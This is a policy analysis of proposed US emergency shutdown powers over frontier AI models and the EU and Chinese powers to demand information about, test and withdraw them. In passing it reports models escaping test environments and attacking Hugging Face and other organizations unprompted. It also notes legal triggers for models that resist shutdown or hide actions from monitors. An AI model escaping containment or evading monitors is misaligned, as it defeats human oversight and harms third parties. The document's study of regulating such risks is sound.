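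Courts have accepted emergency action without a prior hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a dangerous mine immediately. But a mine operator could request temporary relief, get an answer within five days, and then go to court. Under section 8, an AI developer might wait 40 days for an answer and longer to reach a judge, which makes the section more vulnerable to a due process challenge.

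Someone appointed by the Secretary could run the hearing. The government would have to show the developer the information it had relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than most civil cases require.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would remain in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently.

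Breaking an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A large company might accept the fine as a business expense, but its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for willful violations, which is up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The attorney general could also ask the court to enforce the order. If the order was final, the developer could not defend itself there by arguing that the order was invalid.

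### The only route, even for the president

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction made wholly or substantially on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

The section would greatly strengthen the president's legal position because Congress would have authorized orders issued under it. Under Justice Jackson's test in *Youngstown*, presidential power is greatest when the president acts with Congress's authorization. The section would also satisfy judges who look for clear authorization under the major questions doctrine. The bill gives the power to the Secretary, but a president can normally direct a cabinet member and dismiss one who refuses.

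In return, the president and other officials could no longer use export controls or emergency economic powers to avoid section 8's deadlines and hearings, even if they feared a catastrophe. The president might still claim constitutional authority to respond to an attack in progress, but would be acting against a statute, which is when presidential power is weakest.

The clause depends on the reason for an action, which officials could disguise. The June export order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Commerce Department could have said that the order protected national security in general and involved no judgment about catastrophe. A court could examine whether that was the real reason, but the evidence might be classified. The clause may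 also have an odd result, since an official who expected a moderate harm could still use export controls, while one who expected more than 50 deaths would have to follow section 8.

The clause would also do little about informal pressure. When the NSA asked companies to pause their code-breaking research, it apparently issued no order, so a court would have had nothing to declare unenforceable.

### The kill switch bill

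On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House, which proposes a different shutdown power. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) links the bill to the hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well a group of its models, including an unreleased one, could break into computer systems. The models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The bill's text is dated July 13, apparently before the hack became public, so the incident may have hastened the bill's introduction more than it shaped its content.

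The bill would require developers to maintain a way to shut their models down, without which an order to do so would be useless. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to switching the model off. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, and officials would check that it had obeyed, if necessary by inspecting its premises.

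| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Level of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage; none for loss of control |
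| Companies covered | Any developer above the computing threshold | Those with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No stated limit |
| Decision on the company's challenge | Within 30 days | Within 5 days |
| Court review | Only after a final order | Within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

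Under the kill switch bill, Homeland Security could act on a much smaller harm than the Commerce Secretary could under the FRONTIER Act, or without any harm if a model had resisted a shutdown or hidden its actions from a monitor. But Homeland Security would have to wait for such an incident, whereas the Commerce Secretary could act on test results alone. The kill switch bill would therefore do little about a weapons risk that evaluators found before anyone exploited it. It would help officials investigate a suspected incident by giving them subpoena power, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

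The kill switch bill might not have covered the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI said happened during an internal evaluation, because the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Officials could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. The sponsors should clarify whether the exclusion covers escapes from tests, because such an escape is one of the likelier ways to lose control of an unreleased model. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the FRONTIER Act to address containment too.

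If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they could conflict. One would prevent any other law from authorizing a halt on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to section 8, and the kill switch bill does not. Homeland Security would have to argue that it was responding to a past incident rather than a future risk, though in practice an official who shuts down a runaway model is responding to both.

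### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a broader power that would let the government block any release, internal training or internal use that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the industry's overall pace.

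"Unacceptable" could cover much smaller or more distant harms than section 8 does. It would also give officials more discretion, which is probably why Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. He has not specified a standard of proof, a time limit or a way to challenge decisions in court, so his process is hard to compare with the FRONTIER Act's.

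Under the speed limit, a developer whose new model was significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to improve the next generation. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays an Axios report, gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. Officials would need to establish only that the model was much more capable, not predict a disaster as they would for an emergency order. The limit would cover the internal research model that section 8 handles badly.

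The wait would be difficult to enforce. Officials would have to know which model a company's engineers were using and for what, because the same coding model can work on ordinary software or on code for training AI. Amodei's embedded evaluators, with access much like an employee's, could check this. Someone would also have to decide how large a gain in ability counts as significant. Otherwise a company might release many small improvements to avoid the wait.

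Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The 14-day wait is at most a quarter as long as the one its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require. Companies have a reason not to wait longer than their competitors, which is also an argument for a rule that binds them all.

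Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, although support for some power to block models had grown. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that included such a power, a duty of care for AI companies and limits on state laws. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University quoted by Stanton, expected them to try to regulate AI but thought the administration would veto the result.

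### Misuse, error, capture and China

A president could use a shutdown power to punish a company that had criticized the government, or to help a rival. Section 8 offers some protection by requiring written reasons, notice to Congress and time limits. But an unpublished provisional order could ruin a launch without any court ruling on whether it was justified. Supporters can fairly reply that the June export order had even fewer safeguards, so rejecting section 8 would not remove the danger of misuse. Congress could reduce that danger further by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week.

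Officials could also suspend a model by mistake. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earned half of it from the suspended model, a 45-day order would cost it about $1.2 billion, which is more than the property damage that counts as a catastrophe. Its customers would lose money too, and a hospital or bank that relied on the model might face danger. Section 8 provides no compensation for a mistaken order. The best protections are narrow orders and good tests, but the July bill doesn't give the government power to run such tests itself. Still, officials can lift a mistaken suspension but can't undo a mass-casualty attack, so it makes sense to act before the evidence is certain if the possible harm is large enough.

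Another objection is that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In September, Sacks had argued for holding AI companies accountable through product liability instead of an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But liability applies after the harm, so it cannot stop an imminent attack.

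Sacks is right that Anthropic's interests matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential October draft that would let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent and met much the same threshold as in section 8. The draft would also have pre-empted some state laws. A month later, Amodei published an essay proposing the lower bar of "unacceptable risk" and arguing that federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states could add to. Because the company may have changed its mind, or the essay may be less precise than the draft, lawmakers should judge the company by the legislative text it supports.

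The risk of regulatory capture is also an argument for a stronger public power. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, and that bank regulators are effective because serious government penalties back them up. A public official's power to issue an emergency order is much closer to that model than monitoring that a company has agreed to. This power also restricts the largest developers most, since they have the most to lose from a suspension.

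The last objection is that the United States would slow itself down while China caught up. This is a weak argument against section 8, because an order would normally stop one model at one company while its American rivals continued, but a stronger one against making every developer wait with each new generation. Amodei responds by proposing to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, blocks on Chinese access to data centers, and better protection of model weights. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

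Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticizes the plan from the other direction in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. If so, a 90-day order or wait can give officials time to deal with a particular model, but it cannot solve the larger problem.

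### An order three weeks before launch

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force when the hypothetical developer refuses a test, three weeks before it plans to release its model. The Secretary knows that the model is good at finding software flaws but has no test results. A provisional order based on the refusal would probably fail at a hearing, because the refusal is not evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk. The company may only be worried about leaks.

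The order could still stop a launch planned for day 21, because the Secretary could take 30 days to decide even if the company asked for a hearing on the day it received the order. The Secretary could also write the order to allow release once an outside evaluator had tested the model and its safeguards had held up. A company that wanted to launch on time would probably agree. This could turn Section 8 into a power to require testing, which Congress did not clearly intend, and no judge could consider an ordinary legal challenge before the launch date.

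The Secretary would have a much stronger case with good evidence. For example, an employee might reveal that the model had written a program that could shut down hundreds of hospitals at once. That would plausibly meet the definition, because the model would have helped with a cyber weapon that could kill more than 50 people. The Secretary could suspend the release and, if the engineers' own use was also dangerous, restrict that too. If the company planned to publish the weights, the order would have to arrive before it did.

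The kill switch bill would help before the launch only if something had already gone wrong inside the company, such as the model hiding its actions from a monitor. Even then, the developer might argue that it was not covered, because the bill applies to companies that make the technology available to others. Under Amodei's plan, the government would already have tested the model. If the model was a large enough advance, the engineers would also have had to wait two or three months before using it to help build its successor, but they could have kept using it for other work.

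## Compulsory powers in the European Union and China

The European Union and China already have laws that let officials demand information about AI models and keep some of them off the market. The European law covers the most capable models and directly addresses catastrophic risks, but by early December 2026 officials were known to have used only the mildest of its powers. The Chinese system requires a check before a public launch, mostly of the content a model produces.

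### Which models the European law covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates many kinds of AI. Its chapter on general-purpose models puts heavier duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced abilities and could do widespread damage, for example to public health or security. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is solely responsible for enforcing this chapter and does so through its AI Office.

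The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. It can raise or lower the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas the official in charge under the FRONTIER Act could only raise it.

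A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies allocate computing power well before they use it, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. Officials can therefore learn of a model months before its release, whereas the American state laws allow developers to wait until release day.

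When it notifies the Commission, a developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the heavier duties. The developer must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer cannot rely on its safeguards in this argument, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still has the underlying risk.

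### Duties and the code of practice

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its computers from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties also cover open-source models.

The European Commission counts it as a serious incident when someone steals a model's weights or when a model copies its own weights out of the company, even if no one is hurt. A developer would therefore have to report the foreign spy's theft in the earlier example.

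The act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also asks them to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and normally to have outside evaluators test it. It asks them to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

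Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the code, but signing changes how they prove that they have met them. The AI Office concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce a fine because of measures they took under it. A company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, because only formal technical standards can do that, once the EU has approved them.

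Most of the relevant developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the code, according to an online answer from the European Commission. Meta declined in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The second objection has some basis, since developers who follow the code are normally expected to use outside evaluators, whereas the act lets them test internally. But Meta could still meet the act's requirements in another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

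### From a question to a recall

The AI Office's first power is to request information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documents that a developer must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can ask the Commission to send a request on the panel's behalf.

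Its second power is to test the model, which no American agency can do over a developer's objection. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention model weights or versions without safeguards. The quoted phrase seems broad enough to cover both, but a developer could dispute that, and no court has ruled on it.

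The third power is to act on the findings. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers to make changes during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

It is unclear whether officials must test a model before they have it withdrawn. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as designed to escalate in sequence, and a developer would surely argue that withdrawal, the harshest measure, cannot require less evidence than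 a milder one. The Commission could reply that in an emergency there may be no time for an evaluation. Based on the wording alone, I think the Commission has the better case, though a court would still ask whether the withdrawal was proportionate.

All these powers depend on fines. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the act's rules, gives false information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a request to restrict or withdraw one. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

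For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $600 million. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day, would take 60 days to reach that amount, but it would then keep growing, and executives could go to prison. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them. The EU fines would also do little to deter a company that had raised billions from investors but had almost no revenue, because its maximum fine would be €15 million.

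### The developer's rights

The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must also protect the trade secrets it obtains.

For other measures, developers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of an EU regulation on product safety checks, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), an unofficial online edition of the act. Under that article, officials must state the exact grounds for a decision and explain how to challenge it. They must give the developer at least ten working days to respond before they act, unless the matter is too urgent. The developer can ask the EU courts to annul the decision but must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision.

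This is more protection than section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give a developer facing a provisional order. However, the European law sets no expiry date for a restriction.

### What officials have done since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The package did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models (law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Articles 51, 91, 92, 93 or 101. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally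 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the office asked some developers how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they follow those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

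The harder cases concern models that broke out of tests. During the summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. The two companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

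OpenAI had also failed to file a required report on an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that the Commission has acknowledged this. A legal duty to report evidently does not guarantee that officials will learn of an incident promptly.

In September, a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic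 replies as probes loom*). It had not announced any Article 92 evaluation, model restriction or fine.

### Models that are not yet on the market

These investigations may settle how far the act covers unreleased models. The act is written as a product law, and most of its duties apply to models "placed on the market" in the EU. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act's definition of a general-purpose model and its scope both exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares quotes, says that experts disagree about what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing.

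The Commission told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. That follows its 2025 guidelines, which do not bind developers or the courts. The guidelines could still help the Commission, because they treat everything a developer builds from one main training run as a single model. If an unreleased version came from the same run as a model already on sale in Europe, officials could argue that the model was on the market when it escaped. Their argument would be weaker for a model from a new training run.

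Internal use raises a similar problem. A company that uses a general-purpose model only for its own internal processes has normally not placed it on the market. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. On that view, a developer whose engineers in Paris or Dublin use a powerful unreleased model may already have duties under the act. If all the engineers are in California, the case for such duties is much weaker, because the act refers to use in the Union. A company that never intended to sell its model in Europe could probably use it at home without answering to the AI Office.

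### Criticisms of the European system

Safety groups complain that the act depends too much on what companies report about themselves. In a November open letter that Uuk describes, three organizations and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission regards informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and would use its formal powers if those fall short. That approach is reasonable for a regulator that had held those powers for only four months and deals with companies that mostly cooperate, but officials can learn whether a developer's own tests missed something only through an evaluation.

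Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can respond to a threat of withdrawal by saying it has shut the model down and is using a different one. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they can require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access. The Commission could partly address this under Article 93 by accepting a company's promise about how it runs its tests and making it binding. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act for the European Parliament, thinks the legal powers are adequate but the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and expertise.

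A developer can also avoid the act by not offering its model in Europe. European customers would lose a useful product, and European hospitals would still be exposed to attackers who used the model elsewhere. The EU's large market gives most commercial developers a good reason to comply, but that reason doesn't apply to a model a company keeps for its own research.

### China's assessment and filing system

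China regulates the service that the public uses. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). In practice, officials apply these requirements to almost any chatbot open to the public.

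The provider runs most of the tests itself or hires someone else to. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labeling training data. The provincial office reviews the file, may test the service itself, and passes the case to the national regulator. The rules on timing are less clear. Under older rules that the Interim Measures refer to, a provider must submit a security assessment before launch but can file its algorithm up to ten working days afterwards. But for public chatbots, the CAC treats a completed filing as a condition of launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed one. A company that builds on a model already on file goes through a simpler registration.

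A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks that providers test for, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer, which includes questions on sensitive subjects such as China's political system.

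These tests would not reveal much about catastrophic risk. A model could pass all of them and still be able to break into a hospital network, because the tests cover its answers to questions and don't include attacks on a simulated network. The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or for biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or passing score for any of these.

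Since September 2025, China has required providers to label AI-generated content. In November 2025, a national standard replaced the 2024 technical document and kept most of its approach. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, with a new article that commits the state to improving the monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not itself create a test for dangerous abilities. Chinese officials published the second version of an AI safety framework in September 2025. It discusses loss of control and weapons misuse at some length, but companies do not have to follow it.

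Under China's Interim Measures, a provider must cooperate with official inspections, explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and give technical help. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious, officials can suspend the service. The measures give companies no special hearing and set no deadline for a decision on a filing, so a developer that disagrees with the regulator has to rely on China's general administrative law.

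Carvao's main criticism is that the Chinese system ties safety to information control and political supervision. A company may fail a review because its product is dangerous or only because the product's output covers a forbidden subject, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. The system's defenders could reply that China already has a process for examining models before release and could add tests for cyber and biological risks without a new law. That is plausible for services offered to the public, but judging a model's advice on pathogens would require experts other than the officials who review political content.

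Another objection is that checks before release slow companies down. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who warned that similar oversight in the United States would make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". The 302 completed filings show that companies can launch products under the Chinese process, but not how long they waited or which products they abandoned. Carvao concludes that a democratic government that wants early review should limit it to clearly defined dangers, set deadlines and allow appeals.

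### Timing, internal use and foreign developers

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | A model's abilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | A generative AI service open to the public |
| Before release | Notification and the developer's own risk assessment, with no approval needed | A security assessment and, in practice, a completed filing |
| Who tests | The developer; the AI Office or its experts if they choose to | The provider or a firm it hires; officials during their review |
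| Main concerns | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Political and other harmful content |
| Internal use | Probably covered in the EU; disputed for models in testing | Exempt |
| Foreign developers | Covered if they offer a model in the EU | Officials can block services that break the rules |

The Interim Measures expressly exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore use a model with dangerous abilities internally for a year without filing anything under the measures. A developer that only publishes a model's weights may also be exempt, since it is not obviously providing a service.

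The EU and China reach foreign developers in different ways. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it puts a model on the European market, and the Commission can fine it a share of its worldwide revenue. China's regulator can have a foreign service blocked, and Chinese companies that build public services on someone else's model are supposed to use one filed with the regulator. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the threat of blocking gives the regulator no leverage over them. European officials, by contrast, can demand answers from an American company about a model it developed in California if it wants to sell the model in Europe.

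### The reluctant developer in Brussels and Beijing

Suppose the hypothetical American developer plans to include Europe in its launch in three weeks. If its training run was above the threshold, it should have notified the Commission long ago, so the AI Office would know about the model. The office could demand the company's test results within a few days. If the response was inadequate, it could consult the member states' board and request access to the model. A developer that refused could face a fine of up to 3% of its revenue, although it might argue in court that the AI Office had no power over an unreleased model.

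Three weeks contain 15 working days, and the developer is entitled to ten of them to respond before officials restrict its model, unless the officials can show that the matter is urgent. The AI Office would therefore have to collect its evidence and propose a restriction within the first week. It would more likely finish after the launch, when it could still have the model withdrawn from customers in Europe. Withdrawal would be of little use if the developer had already published the weights.

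The developer could also release the model only in the United States. The AI Office would then have little power over the developer, whose engineers in California could keep using the model.

The Chinese rules would affect this developer only if it offered its model to the public in China. A Chinese company in the same position could not expect to launch a public chatbot in three weeks without a completed filing, and refusing an inspection could prevent the launch. Chinese officials would then have more power over the release than officials in Brussels or Washington. But if they ran only the standard tests, they could approve the model without learning that it could break into well-defended networks.

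## How national AI plans become agency powers

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The process took more than five years, but the Commission now has a power it can use. The US and British governments have also promised to deal with the risks of frontier models, but by December 2026 neither had a law that let its evaluators examine a model without the developer's consent.

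### The steps from a promise to a power

In the United States, creating a new power over private companies usually takes six steps. The White House announces a policy, and the president or a department assigns the work to an agency. Congress passes a statute that imposes duties on companies and appropriates money in a separate law. The agency then writes regulations to fill in the details and eventually enforces them.

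| Step | Who can block it | What the agency can do if nothing follows |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | White House advisers, a later president | Little that it could not do before |
| Assignment | The president, the department's secretary | Run a voluntary program with its existing money |
| Statute | Committee chairs, party leaders, 41 senators, the president | Enforce duties that the statute itself spells out, with the staff it has |
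| Appropriation | Either chamber of Congress, the president | Hire people and prepare rules |
| Regulation | White House reviewers, courts, Congress, a later administration | Warn companies and hope that they comply |
| First enforcement | The agency's leaders, government lawyers, courts | Use the power again, with a better idea of its limits |

Most proposals that need a statute fail in Congress. A committee chair can decline to hold a vote on a bill, and party leaders can keep it off the floor. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can usually stop one. The president can veto a bill that passes, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override it. Any bill that has not become law by January 3, 2027, when the current two-year Congress ends, has to start again.

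A new statute often only "authorizes" a sum that Congress may later appropriate, and the appropriations committees can provide less or nothing. Regulations bring further delay because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it issues a final rule. Companies can then challenge the rule in court.

The steps do not always come in this order. Congress has appropriated money for CAISI although it has never passed a statute establishing the center. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act, so he did not need a new statute, but his successor could revoke the order without Congress.

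### What the AI Action Plan asked CAISI to do

In January 2025, President Trump ordered three of his advisers to produce an AI action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, warns in a short section on frontier models that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

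The section recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies with expertise in weapons and hacking. CAISI would also look for backdoors and other dangers in AI systems from adversary countries. The remaining recommendations are to recruit leading AI researchers into government and to keep the government's tests up to date.

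The White House called these "recommended policy actions". In that section it set no deadlines, did not ask Congress for new powers, and did not explain what CAISI should do if a developer declined to partner with it.

The plan's next section, on biosecurity, is much firmer. The White House wanted to require institutions with federal research funding to get synthetic DNA from providers that screen orders and verify customers, and it asked for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The government had leverage over these institutions because it funded them, and it had no comparable leverage over frontier developers. Even so, the plan recognized the difference between voluntary commitments and enforceable rules, yet for frontier models it recommended cooperation and did not ask Congress for an alternative.

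On the day the plan came out, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. He welcomed the section on evaluations and said the government needed the personnel, expertise and "authorities" to guard against these risks. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that CAISI cannot issue regulations, though its findings could lead other agencies to do so if those findings revealed risks that existing rules could address.

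CAISI did much of what the plan recommended. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and signed agreements with three more American developers in May 2026. It needed no new statute for either. But the plan's assignment was enough only while developers cooperated and the White House supported the work. In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

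### The Great American AI Act draft

In January 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave a House subcommittee few details of the legislation that the White House planned to recommend, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). In March the White House published a four-page framework covering, among other subjects, the protection of children and the energy costs of data centers. The framework had no legal force, but Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) reports that the administration wanted it to supersede state laws and hoped to turn it into "legislation that the President can sign".

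House members wrote a far more detailed proposal. On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page text was a discussion draft, which has no bill number and cannot go to a committee vote. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the sponsors published it as a draft to invite comments.

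The draft would turn parts of the state laws into national duties. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. Developers that failed to comply would face civil penalties and court orders. The Commerce Secretary could write rules setting minimum quality standards.

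CAISI would get a permanent place in law. Its one real authority would be to run the licensing system for the independent organizations that audit developers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. It would therefore have a say over who examines a frontier developer, but no right to examine the developer's models itself. Its guidance for developers would be voluntary. When the sponsors wrote the narrower FRONTIER Act in July, they gave the licensing job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce instead.

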